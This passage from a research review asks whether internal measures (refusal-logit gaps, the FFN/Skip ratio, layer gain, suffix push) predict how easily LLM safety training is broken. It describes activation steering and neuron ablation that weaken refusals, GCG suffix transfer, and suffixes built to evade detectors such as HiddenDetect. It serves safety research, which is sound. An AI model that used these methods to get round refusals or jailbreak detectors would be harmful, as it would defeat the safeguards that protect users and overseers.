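| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 9% | 0.71 | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 | 48% | 0.22 | 82% |

Within each row, the altered model has a higher score than the original and is easier to attack. Across rows, the score predicts poorly how easy a model is to attack. The original Qwen has the lowest score of all six models but is far easier to attack than the other two originals. The original Gemma and the altered Qwen have the same score, but the attack succeeds on 3% of requests to the original Gemma and 82% of requests to the altered Qwen.

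The researchers warn against comparing scores between architectures because the scores depend on the scale of a model's activations. At the embedding layer, the altered Llama's score reached 25.4 and the altered Gemma's stayed below 1, a difference they attribute to scale rather than vulnerability. Like Kent's susceptibility ratio, the score requires running an attack.

### Predicting what a perturbation will do

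Developers also change a model's activations for harmless reasons, such as making it more formal, by adding a fixed vector to them. This is called activation steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested its side effects on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some steering vectors raised the success rate of simple prompt attacks by up to 57%, and others lowered it by up to 50%. Part of the effect depended on how much the vector overlapped with the refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Removing the overlapping part consistently weakened the effect.

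Overlap with the refusal direction probably doesn't explain why random vectors work. A random vector twice as long as a 4,096-entry activation typically has a component along the refusal direction equal to about 3% of the activation's length. When Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues shifted Llama-3-8B's activations by 6% along its refusal direction, the model complied with only 8% of requests, compared with 17% in Korznikov and colleagues' test of much longer random vectors. The comparison is rough because the layers and requests differed.

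Dilution may be a better explanation. After normalisation, adding a random perturbation twice as long as the activation reduces the original activation to about 45% of its strength, which weakens whatever signal leads the model to refuse. This would make a model comply even if no layer amplified the perturbation.

Amplification may matter more for perturbations in well-chosen directions. In *Steering in the Shadows*, Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025) report a high-gain region in the residual stream where small perturbations in the right direction grow as the model generates text.

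The best evidence on prediction comes from ordinary steering. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question. They labelled 1.4 million answers by whether the steering was too weak, successful or so strong that the answer no longer made sense. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. For some concepts, steering went from too weak to too strong over a narrow range of strengths.

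They then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens. It compares the activations at several layers with and without the steering vector on the same text, which avoids comparing predictions from two different texts. For the more predictable of two steering methods, the classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, so a common outcome doesn't dominate, and its maximum is 1.

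The classifier relied mostly on the direction in which the activations moved, especially how closely the change followed the steering vector. The size of the change mattered less, even though the classifier also had the steering vector's length and strength and could in principle have worked out the gain. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the predictive information.

Fan and colleagues also used the predictions to try the most promising strengths first. They found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The method still requires perturbing the model and generating a few tokens at each strength. They also trained the classifier on labelled examples of harmless steering and did not test whether it can predict when a model will stop refusing.

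## A one-number fragility score tested on 13 models

Fan and colleagues had to perturb the model to predict whether steering would work. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks proposed the FFN/Skip ratio, which takes only one ordinary forward pass and no perturbation. They suggested that the ratio could serve as a score for how fragile a model's safety training is.

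### What the ratio compares

Safety-trained models usually commit to refusing or complying in the first token of their reply. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) measured this commitment with the refusal logit gap, which is the highest logit among words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the highest logit among words that open a compliant reply, such as "Certainly". Liu and colleagues use the average logit of each group instead. They predict a refusal when the gap is positive, and this matched what the models did on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families.

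Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can split the gap into contributions from different parts of the network, if one ignores the final normalisation step. Let d be the direction in the residual stream that raises the refusal words' logits relative to the compliant ones. If h is the residual stream entering the last layer and f is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, the ratio is

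FFN/Skip = |d·f| / |d·h|.

For example, if the stream entering the last layer contributes 10 to the gap and the feed-forward block adds 5.7, the ratio is 0.57, which is the value for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. A higher ratio means that more of the preference for refusing comes from the end of the network and less from earlier layers.

The ratio measures concentration, not amplification. A block that added 5.7 to the gap regardless of its input would have zero gain but could still have a ratio of 0.57. The ratio also measures concentration by depth rather than by number of neurons. Liu and colleagues estimated that the refusal signal was concentrated in about 37 neurons in Qwen3-4B and 284 in Qwen2.5-7B, yet Qwen2.5-7B has the higher ratio.

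The ratio leaves out two other things that matter to an attacker. It uses absolute values, so a block that pushes towards compliance gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards refusal. It also doesn't reflect the size of the margin. Contributions of 10 and 5.7 make a gap of 15.7, while contributions of 1 and 0.57 make a gap of only 1.57, but both pairs give a ratio of 0.57.

### The fit and its exceptions

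In each model, Liu and colleagues disabled 50 feed-forward neurons that appeared to matter for refusal and measured the percentage drop in the refusal gap. Across 13 models from four families, a linear regression on the ratio explained 81% of the variation in that drop (R² = 0.81). Treating the 13 models as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for R² of roughly 0.48 to 0.94, but the real uncertainty is larger because models from one family share much of their design and training.

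Some models fit badly. The gap fell by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, although their ratios were 0.62 and 0.20. It did not fall in Gemma-2 or Gemma-4. Liu and colleagues think feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2 carry a refusal signal, but attention cancels it before it reaches the output. They also found that their standard way of choosing neurons picks the wrong ones in Gemma models unless corrected, so an effect of zero might partly reflect a poor choice of neurons.

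The paper gives both the ratio and the fall for six models in a comparison of methods for choosing neurons. It gives different ratios for some of these models elsewhere.

| Model | Ratio | Ratio elsewhere in the paper | Fall in refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 6.10 | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.22, 0.33 | 30% |
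| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 0.43 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 58% |

For these six models, R² is only 0.11, whereas model family (Qwen or Llama) accounts for 43% of the variation. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the strong fit across all 13 probably depends a good deal on the other seven, including the Gemma models in which nothing happened.

The conflicting ratios matter because Liu and colleagues also use them to predict whether disabling neurons will work. They expect it to work when the ratio is above 0.3 and to fail when it is below 0.2. Qwen3.5-4B has a ratio of 0.32 in one table and 0.14 in another, which lead to opposite predictions. Some of the second set of ratios come from an experiment on switching a model's language, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but Qwen3-4B's ratio in that set is the same as its refusal ratio.

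It is also unclear which version of the ratio produced the fit. The formula counts only the feed-forward block's output, but the paper's discussion describes the ratio as covering the last layer's total contribution, including signals that attention passes on. A version restricted to the feed-forward block had an R² of 0.52.

The result also depends on how the neurons are chosen. In Llama-3.2-3B, neurons chosen by a gradient-based method lowered the gap by 49% instead of 34%. Using the largest drop from any method for each of the six models raises R² only to 0.16. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the best selection method differed between Llama and Qwen. It also found that two methods could pick largely different components and both make a model refuse more, which suggests that refusal does not depend on one unique set of components.

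A low ratio may therefore mean only that the weak point is outside the last feed-forward block, on which the score is based. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama-2 in which disabling a single attention head raised attack success from 4% to 64%. The score could easily miss a weakness like that.

### Refusing in different words

Disabling 50 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 feed-forward neurons caused a large fall in the gap and changed the form of the model's response to 80% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The most common change, on 296 requests, was from a stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") to a warning that the activity is illegal and unethical. Liu and colleagues classed only three responses as compliant, and all three contained disclaimers.

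The warnings persisted even with 500 neurons disabled. For seven requests about suicide, the model refused more firmly than before. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control the wording of a refusal, and that the tendency not to help lies deeper in the network.

The number of harmful responses could be higher than three. Another 96 responses changed from refusals to "unclear", a category that included the openings of stories and articles. Some of these began to produce the kind of text requested before changing course. If all 96 were harmful, the compliance rate would be 19% instead of 0.6%.

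Even that would not explain the result of a smaller test in the same paper, which used the 16 harmful requests the researchers had used to choose the neurons. The unaltered model refused 14 of them, and with the 50 neurons disabled it "complied" with 12 of those 14 (86%). If the real compliance rate were 0.6%, this result would essentially never happen by chance.

The most likely explanation is the difference in scoring. In the large test, a response had to contain harmful content to count as compliant, and warnings had their own category. The small test sorted responses of up to 60 tokens into just two groups, and the paper gives no rule for telling compliance from refusal. If the small test counted anything other than a stock refusal as compliance, the matching figure from the large test would be 395 of 520, or 76%, and 12 out of 14 would be unsurprising. The small test also reused the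 requests that had guided the choice of neurons, which may have raised its figure a little.

Published scoring rules would classify these responses differently. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) would count most of the warnings as refusals because its phrase list includes "is illegal and unethical". So would *TuCo* (2025), whose list includes both "illegal" and "unethical". The warnings usually lack the example phrases in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), such as "sorry" and "can't assist". Keyword scores for harm can be even worse. In an example from *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a polite refusal scores 30 for harm because it mentions harm and illegality, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores zero. Reading the responses avoids this problem, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) did so to check that its non-refusals were harmful.

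The refusal gap has a similar limitation, because it compares only two short lists of words and misses replies that open with anything else. Disabling the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B lowered the gap by 49% to 64%, depending on the prompts and the calculation. The gap was still positive on average, so by the researchers' rule the model should still have opened with a refusal. Instead it often opened with words like "Hacking into", which are on neither list.

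Similar falls in the gap can also come with different changes in behaviour. In a small test of Llama-3.2-3B, like the one on Qwen3-4B, the gap fell by 47%, compared with 49% in Qwen3-4B. But only 5 of 12 refusals flipped, compared with 12 of 14 in Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher ratio, so the score ranks the two models in the wrong order on this outcome, although the samples are tiny.

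A percentage also doesn't show how much of the gap is left. For example, a model whose gap falls by 60% from 15 still has a gap of 6, while one whose gap falls by 30% from 3 has only 2.1 left and is closer to complying. Comparing the raw gaps would not solve this, because Li and Liu warn that the scale of the gaps depends on the tokenizer and the word lists.

### Comparing models without attacking them

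In an August 2026 post for a wider audience, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported that the ratio explained 81% of the variance in how vulnerable each model's safety behaviour was to a small targeted change. Unit 42 called the ratio a candidate fragility score that would let security teams compare models without first running red-team campaigns, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The research paper makes the same suggestion more briefly.

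The regression doesn't support this use. It predicted a fall in the refusal gap, and a large fall produced almost no harmful compliance in the one model for which the paper classifies hundreds of responses. Unit 42 cites the 80% figure but omits the three compliant responses. It also describes refusal as a thin layer that companies should back up with external filters, and recommends its own products for this. The advice to use several defences is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the ratio.

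The threat is also narrow, because disabling neurons requires the same control over the running model as an activation-level attack, and most attackers can change only the prompt.

Li and Liu had already attacked six of the models for which Liu and colleagues later published ratios, so the ratios can be roughly checked against a real attack. Li and Liu tried eight adversarial suffixes on each AdvBench request and counted a success if at least one produced a reply that a judge model rated as both compliant and on topic. The ratios below all come from the list compiled for the language experiment.

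| Model | FFN/Skip ratio | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.03 | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.96 | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.10 | 82.9% |

The rank correlation is −0.03, or 0.26 if Qwen2.5-7B's ratio is really 1.06. The model with the lowest ratio was among the easier ones to attack, and the one with the highest was the hardest. Every success rate is above 80%, so the models differ too little for this result to show that the ratio is useless. But a low ratio doesn't guarantee safety, since Qwen3-32B would pass a test based on the 0.2 cutoff and still complied with more than nine in ten requests.

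In a fair test, researchers would fix the formula and the cutoffs before seeing any results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cutoffs from the data, and they tested the line on the same 13 models they had fitted it to. Predictions about vulnerability often fail when researchers commit to them before seeing results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two sets of models trained on different safety data had average vulnerabilities of 0.25 and 0.49, contrary to the preregistered expectation.

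The test would also need to use new models, preferably from new families, and measure actual attack success. The ratio would have to predict this better than the model's family does, since family was the better predictor among the six models in the first table.

Using real attacks as the outcome is probably the most important of these changes. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined internal scores that are good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, including one based on refusal logits. The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests with jailbreak prompts, and 27 of these attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. The probability that a score ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one was between 0.145 and 0.248, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the scores tended to rate successful attacks as *less* dangerous. A filter based on the main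 score blocked 14.8% of the successful attacks and 42.5% of those that would have failed anyway.

These scores rank prompts and the FFN/Skip ratio ranks models, but both involve the same mistake of validating a score on one outcome and using it for another. The model's internal features do seem to contain the information needed for a better score. Luo, Deng and colleagues used the same features to train a predictor on the results of actual attacks. It ranked successful attacks above failed ones 93% of the time on requests it had not seen, but only 72.5% of the time on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts.

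## Adversarial suffixes and what predicts their success

A quick internal measure of vulnerability to adversarial suffixes would be especially useful because suffixes take a lot of computing to find, yet any user can paste one into a prompt. No published study appears to have correlated Jacobian norms or Lyapunov exponents with suffix success across language models, so it is unknown whether amplification predicts these attacks. The nearest evidence comes from related questions, such as which suffixes work within a single model.

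### Why gain is an indirect guide

The standard method for finding suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string that makes one particular compliant reply more likely. High gain helps the attacker only if it moves the output towards that reply. When its prompt changes, a model with high gain might just switch between different refusals.

An adversarial suffix is more than a small perturbation. It leaves the embeddings of the original request unchanged but adds new ones, which attention mixes into the activations that follow, moving them far from normal. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measured how far using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from typical data by how much that data normally varies. The median was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful requests, but 7.1 for prompts with GCG suffixes. A Jacobian computed at the original request may be a poor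 guide to the model's behaviour that far away.

*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) argues that an attack's success depends on the perturbation's size multiplied by the model's local sensitivity. This is the first-order formula without the margin, and the paper derives it for continuous changes to embeddings. It is unclear how to measure the size of a suffix. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) uses the suffix's length instead of a norm. For a simplified transformer trained against suffixes of length M, the paper's bound on the error under attack depends on √M′/M, where M′ is the length of the attacker's suffix, so quadrupling M′ only doubles this term.

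Adding random noise to the embeddings of a harmful request avoids the problem of discrete tokens. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested this on five models, adjusting the noise until the typical request succeeded in about 1% to 5% of attempts. The required standard deviation was 0.015 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B. Biroli warns against comparing these raw noise levels. Embeddings differ in scale by up to a factor of ten between model families, so the gap may not mean that Llama is five times as sensitive.

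Within one model, all noise samples for a request are nearly the same size, yet some work much better than others. Biroli trained a linear probe to predict these differences in Qwen2.5-3B from the activation at the last token of the perturbed prompt. The probe explained 69% of the variation on requests it had not seen, while a probe on the embeddings explained none. In all five models, the best layer for the probe was 80% to 95% of the way through the network. The outcome therefore depended on how the network transformed the noise, which the noise's size at the input did not predict. However, a human check found that only 14% of the replies the main judge model had flagged in Qwen2.5-3B were harmful, and Biroli's theory does not cover GCG.

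The closest thing to gain in a study of real suffix attacks is a set of singular values. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, bounded the error under attack of a simplified transformer trained on perturbed embeddings. The main term grows with

Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, σ_min is the smallest of them and ε is the size of the perturbations used in training. Very large singular values raise the bound, and so can very small ones.

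Fu and Wang then trained six language models on perturbed embeddings, with and without a penalty on the spread of these singular values. With the penalty, GCG's success rate was lower in four models and higher in two. It fell from 23.6% to 15.6% in Llama-2-7B but rose from 12.6% to 16.4% in Vicuna-7B. Training with the penalty also gave less weight to resisting attacks, so the singular values may not explain either change. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold had no consistent effect.

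Before this training, GCG's success rate on the six models ranged from 11.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 84.6% for Vicuna-7B. That is a much wider range than in Li and Liu's suffix attacks, where every rate was above 80%. Measuring the models' Jacobians and comparing them with GCG's success rates would be an easy first test of whether gain predicts the success of suffix attacks.

### Which suffixes work on which requests

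The most detailed evidence on internal predictors concerns transfer, the use of a suffix on a request or model other than the one it was made for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. They used a judge model to label which attacks succeeded, and its labels matched a human checker's on 98.65% of 2,000 replies.

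They related success to three quantities, all measured at the layer where the refusal direction had the strongest effect on behaviour:

- *Refusal connectivity* is the component of the request's activation along the refusal direction, before the suffix is added.
- *Suffix push* is the amount by which the suffix reduces that component.
- *Orthogonal shift* is the length of the rest of the change, at right angles to the refusal direction.

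The table shows a logistic regression on all three quantities, which allowed for some requests and suffixes succeeding more often than others. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
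| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

By the fitted formula, a typical suffix on a typical request succeeds 2.9% of the time in Qwen, and a suffix whose push is one standard deviation above average succeeds 39% of the time. The same increase in Llama-3.2 raises the rate only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

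Connectivity and push are much like a margin and a movement towards the boundary. Connectivity minus push is the component along the refusal direction that remains after the suffix is added. If a model refuses whenever this component exceeds some threshold, the margin at that layer is the connectivity minus the threshold. The signs in the table fit this interpretation, but Ball and colleagues did not measure a threshold. They also scaled each quantity by its own standard deviation, so the coefficients don't show whether a unit of push cancels a unit of connectivity.

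On its own, connectivity had a significant effect only in Vicuna. One reason may be that connectivity has a single value per request, so there were effectively only 100 data points. Another may be that a strong suffix moves different requests to similar places. Requests that started with higher connectivity would then also receive a larger push, and the two effects would cancel unless the regression included both.

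Orthogonal shift is the most informative of the three about amplification, because it measures how far the activation moves without regard to refusal. On its own, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with higher success in all four models, with coefficients between 0.08 and 2.54. Once the regression included push, the effect of orthogonal shift was much smaller in three models and negative in two. Suffixes that move the activation a long way seem to succeed mainly because they also move it away from refusal. Llama-3.2 is a partial exception, since orthogonal shift still had about half the effect of push there.

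Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

These results describe only pairs that had already been tested, because Ball and colleagues assessed the regression on the same data they had fitted it to. Calculating push also requires a suffix and one forward pass of the model on it, though not a full reply and a judge. Push can't be used to rank models, because the researchers standardised it separately within each one.

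Their interventions had weaker effects than the regression might suggest. They had Vicuna rephrase harmful requests and checked whether versions with higher connectivity were harder to attack. The correlation was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama-3.2, so connectivity explained about 1% and 3% of the variation. They also altered the suffix search on Llama-3.2 to favour a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below 1.4% at two others. A larger push can help an attack, but not if favouring it makes the search worse at producing a compliant reply.

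Push and connectivity again had the expected effects on transfer when suffixes made for Llama-3.2 were used on Qwen. In the other direction, too few attacks succeeded to show any effect. An attacker who lacks the target's weights may do better by developing the attack on a similar model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured similarity among 20 open models by checking whether they represented the same prompts as close neighbours. Among the 380 pairings, strong jailbreaks always transferred well between highly similar models and sometimes between dissimilar ones.

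Suffixes also differ greatly in strength within one model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B on 741 harmful requests each. GCG had optimized each suffix for a single request, but most worked on at least 2% of the requests, and some worked on far more. If researchers measure a model's exploitability with only a few suffixes, the result may depend heavily on which ones the search happened to find.

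A ranking of layers would also have to differ between models. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used versions of two Llama models that can stop at an intermediate layer and answer from there. In the Llama-2 version, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests from the HarmBench test set when the model stopped at the earliest exit and 44% when it used all its layers. In the Llama-3 version, nearly all the vulnerability appeared in the later layers.

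### How quickly a damaged suffix fails

*SmoothLLM* (2023) proposed a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and goes with the majority of the results. Its guarantee assumed that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, using attacks based on 500 harmful requests. Success did not drop to zero at any fixed k. It fell along a curve of the form

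success rate = ae^(−bk) + c.

For GCG suffixes on Llama-2, with characters changed one at a time, the fitted values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. These give a success rate of about 31% for an intact suffix, 11% after three changes and 4% after six. The formula had an R² above 0.9 for every combination of model, attack and type of change, but with three adjustable parameters it would fit almost any curve that drops and levels off.

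Kumarappan and Mehrotra derive the exponential by assuming that each change has the same independent chance of breaking the attack. A b of 0.376 makes this chance about 31%. They attribute the shape to a small subset of critical characters, but 31% would make nearly a third of the characters critical. An earlier experiment also suggests that optimised prompts depend on many of their tokens. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) replaced single tokens in optimised prompts and in the natural prompts they imitated. The replacements generally changed the output more in the optimised prompts, including when the replaced token looked like meaningless filler.

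The decay curve measures how fragile the attack is, not how fragile the model is. It shows how easily random changes to a prompt that already works make the model refuse again. An attacker has to go the other way, from an ordinary request to a prompt that works. A suffix might be very hard to find and very easy to break, or the reverse.

The data support this reading. PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request until another complies, generally decayed more slowly than GCG and levelled off at a higher rate. Both attacks were tested on the same two models, so the difference must come from the attacks. In Fu and Wang's tests, GCG succeeded about twice as often on Vicuna-7B as on Llama-2-7B, yet attacks tended to decay faster on Vicuna, which on its own would suggest that Vicuna was the safer model.

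One weakness of the guarantee built on the curve is that it treats the copies of a prompt as independent trials with the same chance that the attack fails, which the researchers estimate by averaging over many suffixes. Suppose the attack still succeeds on 5% of damaged copies. If every suffix has the same 5% chance, an attack succeeds on a majority of ten copies about three times in a million. If instead one suffix in 20 survives any damage and the rest never do, the average is the same but the defence fails for 5% of suffixes. The constant c in the fitted curve is consistent with some suffixes being unusually resistant to damage. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes.

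### Detecting jailbreaks from changes between layers

In *The Laminar Flow Hypothesis*, Rahman (2025) proposed a way to flag jailbreaks from a single forward pass. Let h_l be the activation at the last token after layer l. The "velocity" between two layers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between h_l and h_(l+1), and the "turbulence" is the variance of these velocities over the middle 80% of the layers. Rahman hypothesizes that activations change smoothly across layers for ordinary prompts but erratically for jailbreaks, because jailbreaks create a conflict between safety training and instruction-following.

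Turbulence measures how a single activation changes across layers, whereas a Lyapunov exponent measures how the difference between two activations grows. A network that only rotated its activations, by a different angle at each layer, would therefore be turbulent without amplifying any perturbation.

The evidence is also very limited. Rahman tested ten ordinary prompts and ten hand-written jailbreaks on two small models. None of the prompts had an adversarial suffix. Average turbulence was 75.4% higher for the jailbreaks in Qwen2-1.5B but 22.0% lower in Gemma-2B. Rahman interprets the lower turbulence as a sign of a second, "reflex-based" kind of safety training, but proposed this after seeing the result. In Gemma, a detector that flagged high turbulence would tend to flag ordinary prompts instead of jailbreaks.

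The paper gives no false-alarm or detection rates. Even if a threshold had separated the two groups perfectly, zero false alarms on ten ordinary prompts would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The groups also differed in style as well as intent. One ordinary prompt was a question about the capital of Bangladesh, while the jailbreaks included role-play and fake system commands. There were no harmless role-play prompts for comparison, so turbulence might reflect an unusual style rather than harmful intent.

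There is better evidence that jailbreaks leave some internal trace. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used the internal activations of eight models to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They caution that a layer where the two are easy to separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

*Gradient Cuff* (2024) comes closer to using sensitivity as a detector. It samples several replies to a prompt and rejects the prompt if most are refusals. Otherwise, it estimates how steeply the refusal rate changes when the prompt's embeddings change slightly, and flags the prompt if this gradient is large. The defender uses ordinary prompts to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) compared 100 ordinary prompts with 100 GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B and found that the refusal rate varied differently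 around the two groups.

A likely reason is that many successful suffixes only just succeed, and the probability of compliance is most sensitive when compliance and refusal are about equally likely. High sensitivity would then indicate that an attack has brought the prompt close to the boundary between them, much as Lyapunov exponents rose when an attacked digit neared a classification boundary. It would not predict which models or requests are easy to attack, and a suffix that made compliance nearly certain could go undetected.

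Rahman leaves attacks designed to keep turbulence low to future work. A similar detector, HiddenDetect, flags prompts by how closely their activations align with a refusal direction. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested it on 500 ordinary prompts and 500 with suffixes designed to evade it. The detection rate fell to almost zero, while the attacks still succeeded 81% of the time on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna. An attacker who can compute turbulence could presumably evade detection in a similar way, though this would be harder without access to the model's activations.

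### Predicting vulnerability from a model's replies

Any internal measure should also be compared with predictions based only on a model's replies. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers, including closed models such as GPT-4o. They converted each reply to a vector and placed models with similar replies close together on an eight-dimensional map. They then used the known jailbreak compliance rates of nearby models to predict a new model's rate.

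They tested this on 79 of the models by repeatedly learning from 50 models and predicting the other 29. They measured each model's true success rate on 2,622 prompts. Combining the map with the model's success rate on only 50 of those prompts identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94. Perfect identification would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.25.

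Most of that performance comes from the 50 attacks. The sample's success rate received 84% of the weight in the combined prediction, which is unsurprising because a sample of 50 estimates a true rate of 30% to within about 6.5 percentage points on average. The map alone scored 0.87. It contributes more when there are only a few prompts. With a single prompt, the sample's success rate received only 17% of the weight.

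The map also worked when Helm and colleagues built it from replies to prompts they had classed as non-harmful, with errors similar to those of a map built from a typical harmful category. This version is the most direct alternative to a Jacobian norm or the FFN/Skip ratio because it requires no attack on the new model, although it does require attack results for many other models.

One weakness is the main scoring rule, which counted a reply as a success if it had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. Success rates from a judge model correlated with the rule's rates at 0.86, so the ranking of models probably doesn't depend much on the rule.

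The jailbreak prompts were ready-made messages, not suffixes optimised for each model, so the result may not apply to GCG, but it does set a reasonable baseline. A researcher testing gain as a predictor of suffix attacks could try a few dozen existing suffixes on each model, combine their success rate with the known results for similar models, and check whether adding the Jacobian norm improves the prediction. Prediction could save more computation here than for ready-made prompts, because a full GCG evaluation requires a new search for every model.

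## Transformers trained under a hard limit on sensitivity

If attackers exploit amplification, a developer should be able to make a model harder to attack by limiting its gain during training. The limit may also make the model less capable. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training transformers whose Lipschitz constant, from the token embeddings to the logits, stays below a known number. Softer methods, such as a penalty for sensitivity, lower the gain without guaranteeing a limit.

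### Why ordinary attention has no limit

An attention block averages the tokens' values, using weights it computes by taking the dot product of a token's query vector with every token's key vector and putting the scores through a softmax. The softmax alone doesn't amplify perturbations. Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, correcting earlier papers that gave 1. The amplification comes from the dot product. The block computes queries, keys and values from the same activations, so larger activations make the weights shift faster and also put the values further apart.

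Suppose each activation is a single number, three tokens have activations 0, y and −y, and the queries, keys and values equal the activations. The first token's scores are all zero, so it averages the three values equally and its output is 0. Changing its activation slightly shifts the weights towards y or −y, and differentiating gives a gain of (1 + 2y²)/3. The gain is 1 for y = 1, 67 for y = 10 and about 6,667 for y = 100, so no constant bounds it for every y.

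*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a transformer's inputs come from a finite set, so the Lipschitz constant over those inputs is finite. Most models also normalise each activation before attention, which keeps it from growing too large. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gain of layer normalisation itself grows without limit as the entries of its input become more alike.

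### Limiting each part

Newhouse and colleagues removed normalisation and replaced every other component that had no limit on its sensitivity. They measured the size of a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and a change to a whole text by the largest change at any token.

Ordinary attention computes each score by dividing the dot product of a query and a key by √d, where d is their dimension. This suits random vectors with an RMS of 1, whose dot products are typically around √d. But if two such vectors point the same way, their dot product is d, so with d = 64 the score is 8. Newhouse and colleagues divided by d instead, which keeps the scores between −1 and 1. Earlier work had proved that attention then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, provided its queries, keys and values have an RMS of at most 1. Newhouse and colleagues also divided the output by 3, because a change to the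 input alters the queries, keys and values.

The new scaling might reduce capability because it prevents attention from picking one important word out of a long text. With attention scores between −1 and 1, no token can receive more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. Among 1,000 tokens, a single token can therefore receive at most about 0.7% of the total weight. Larger weight matrices would remove this limitation, but they would also raise the bound on sensitivity.

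Residual connections also needed a change, because x + φ(x) can double a perturbation even when the block φ has a constant of 1. The larger transformers in the study have 24 of these connections, and if each doubled a perturbation, together they could enlarge it almost 17 million times. Each connection therefore computes (23/24)x + (1/24)φ(x) instead, which has a constant of at most 1 whenever φ does.

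That leaves the weight matrices, which training would normally enlarge. After every training step, Newhouse and colleagues pushed each matrix's gain back below a chosen cap. Spectral normalisation does this by shrinking all of a matrix's singular values by the same factor. Spectral soft cap instead replaces each singular value σ with σ − ασ³, then applies σ + ασ³ to the result. With α = 0.1, this shrinks a singular value of 1 by 2.7% and one of 0.1 by only 0.0003%, so the smaller singular values stay mostly intact.

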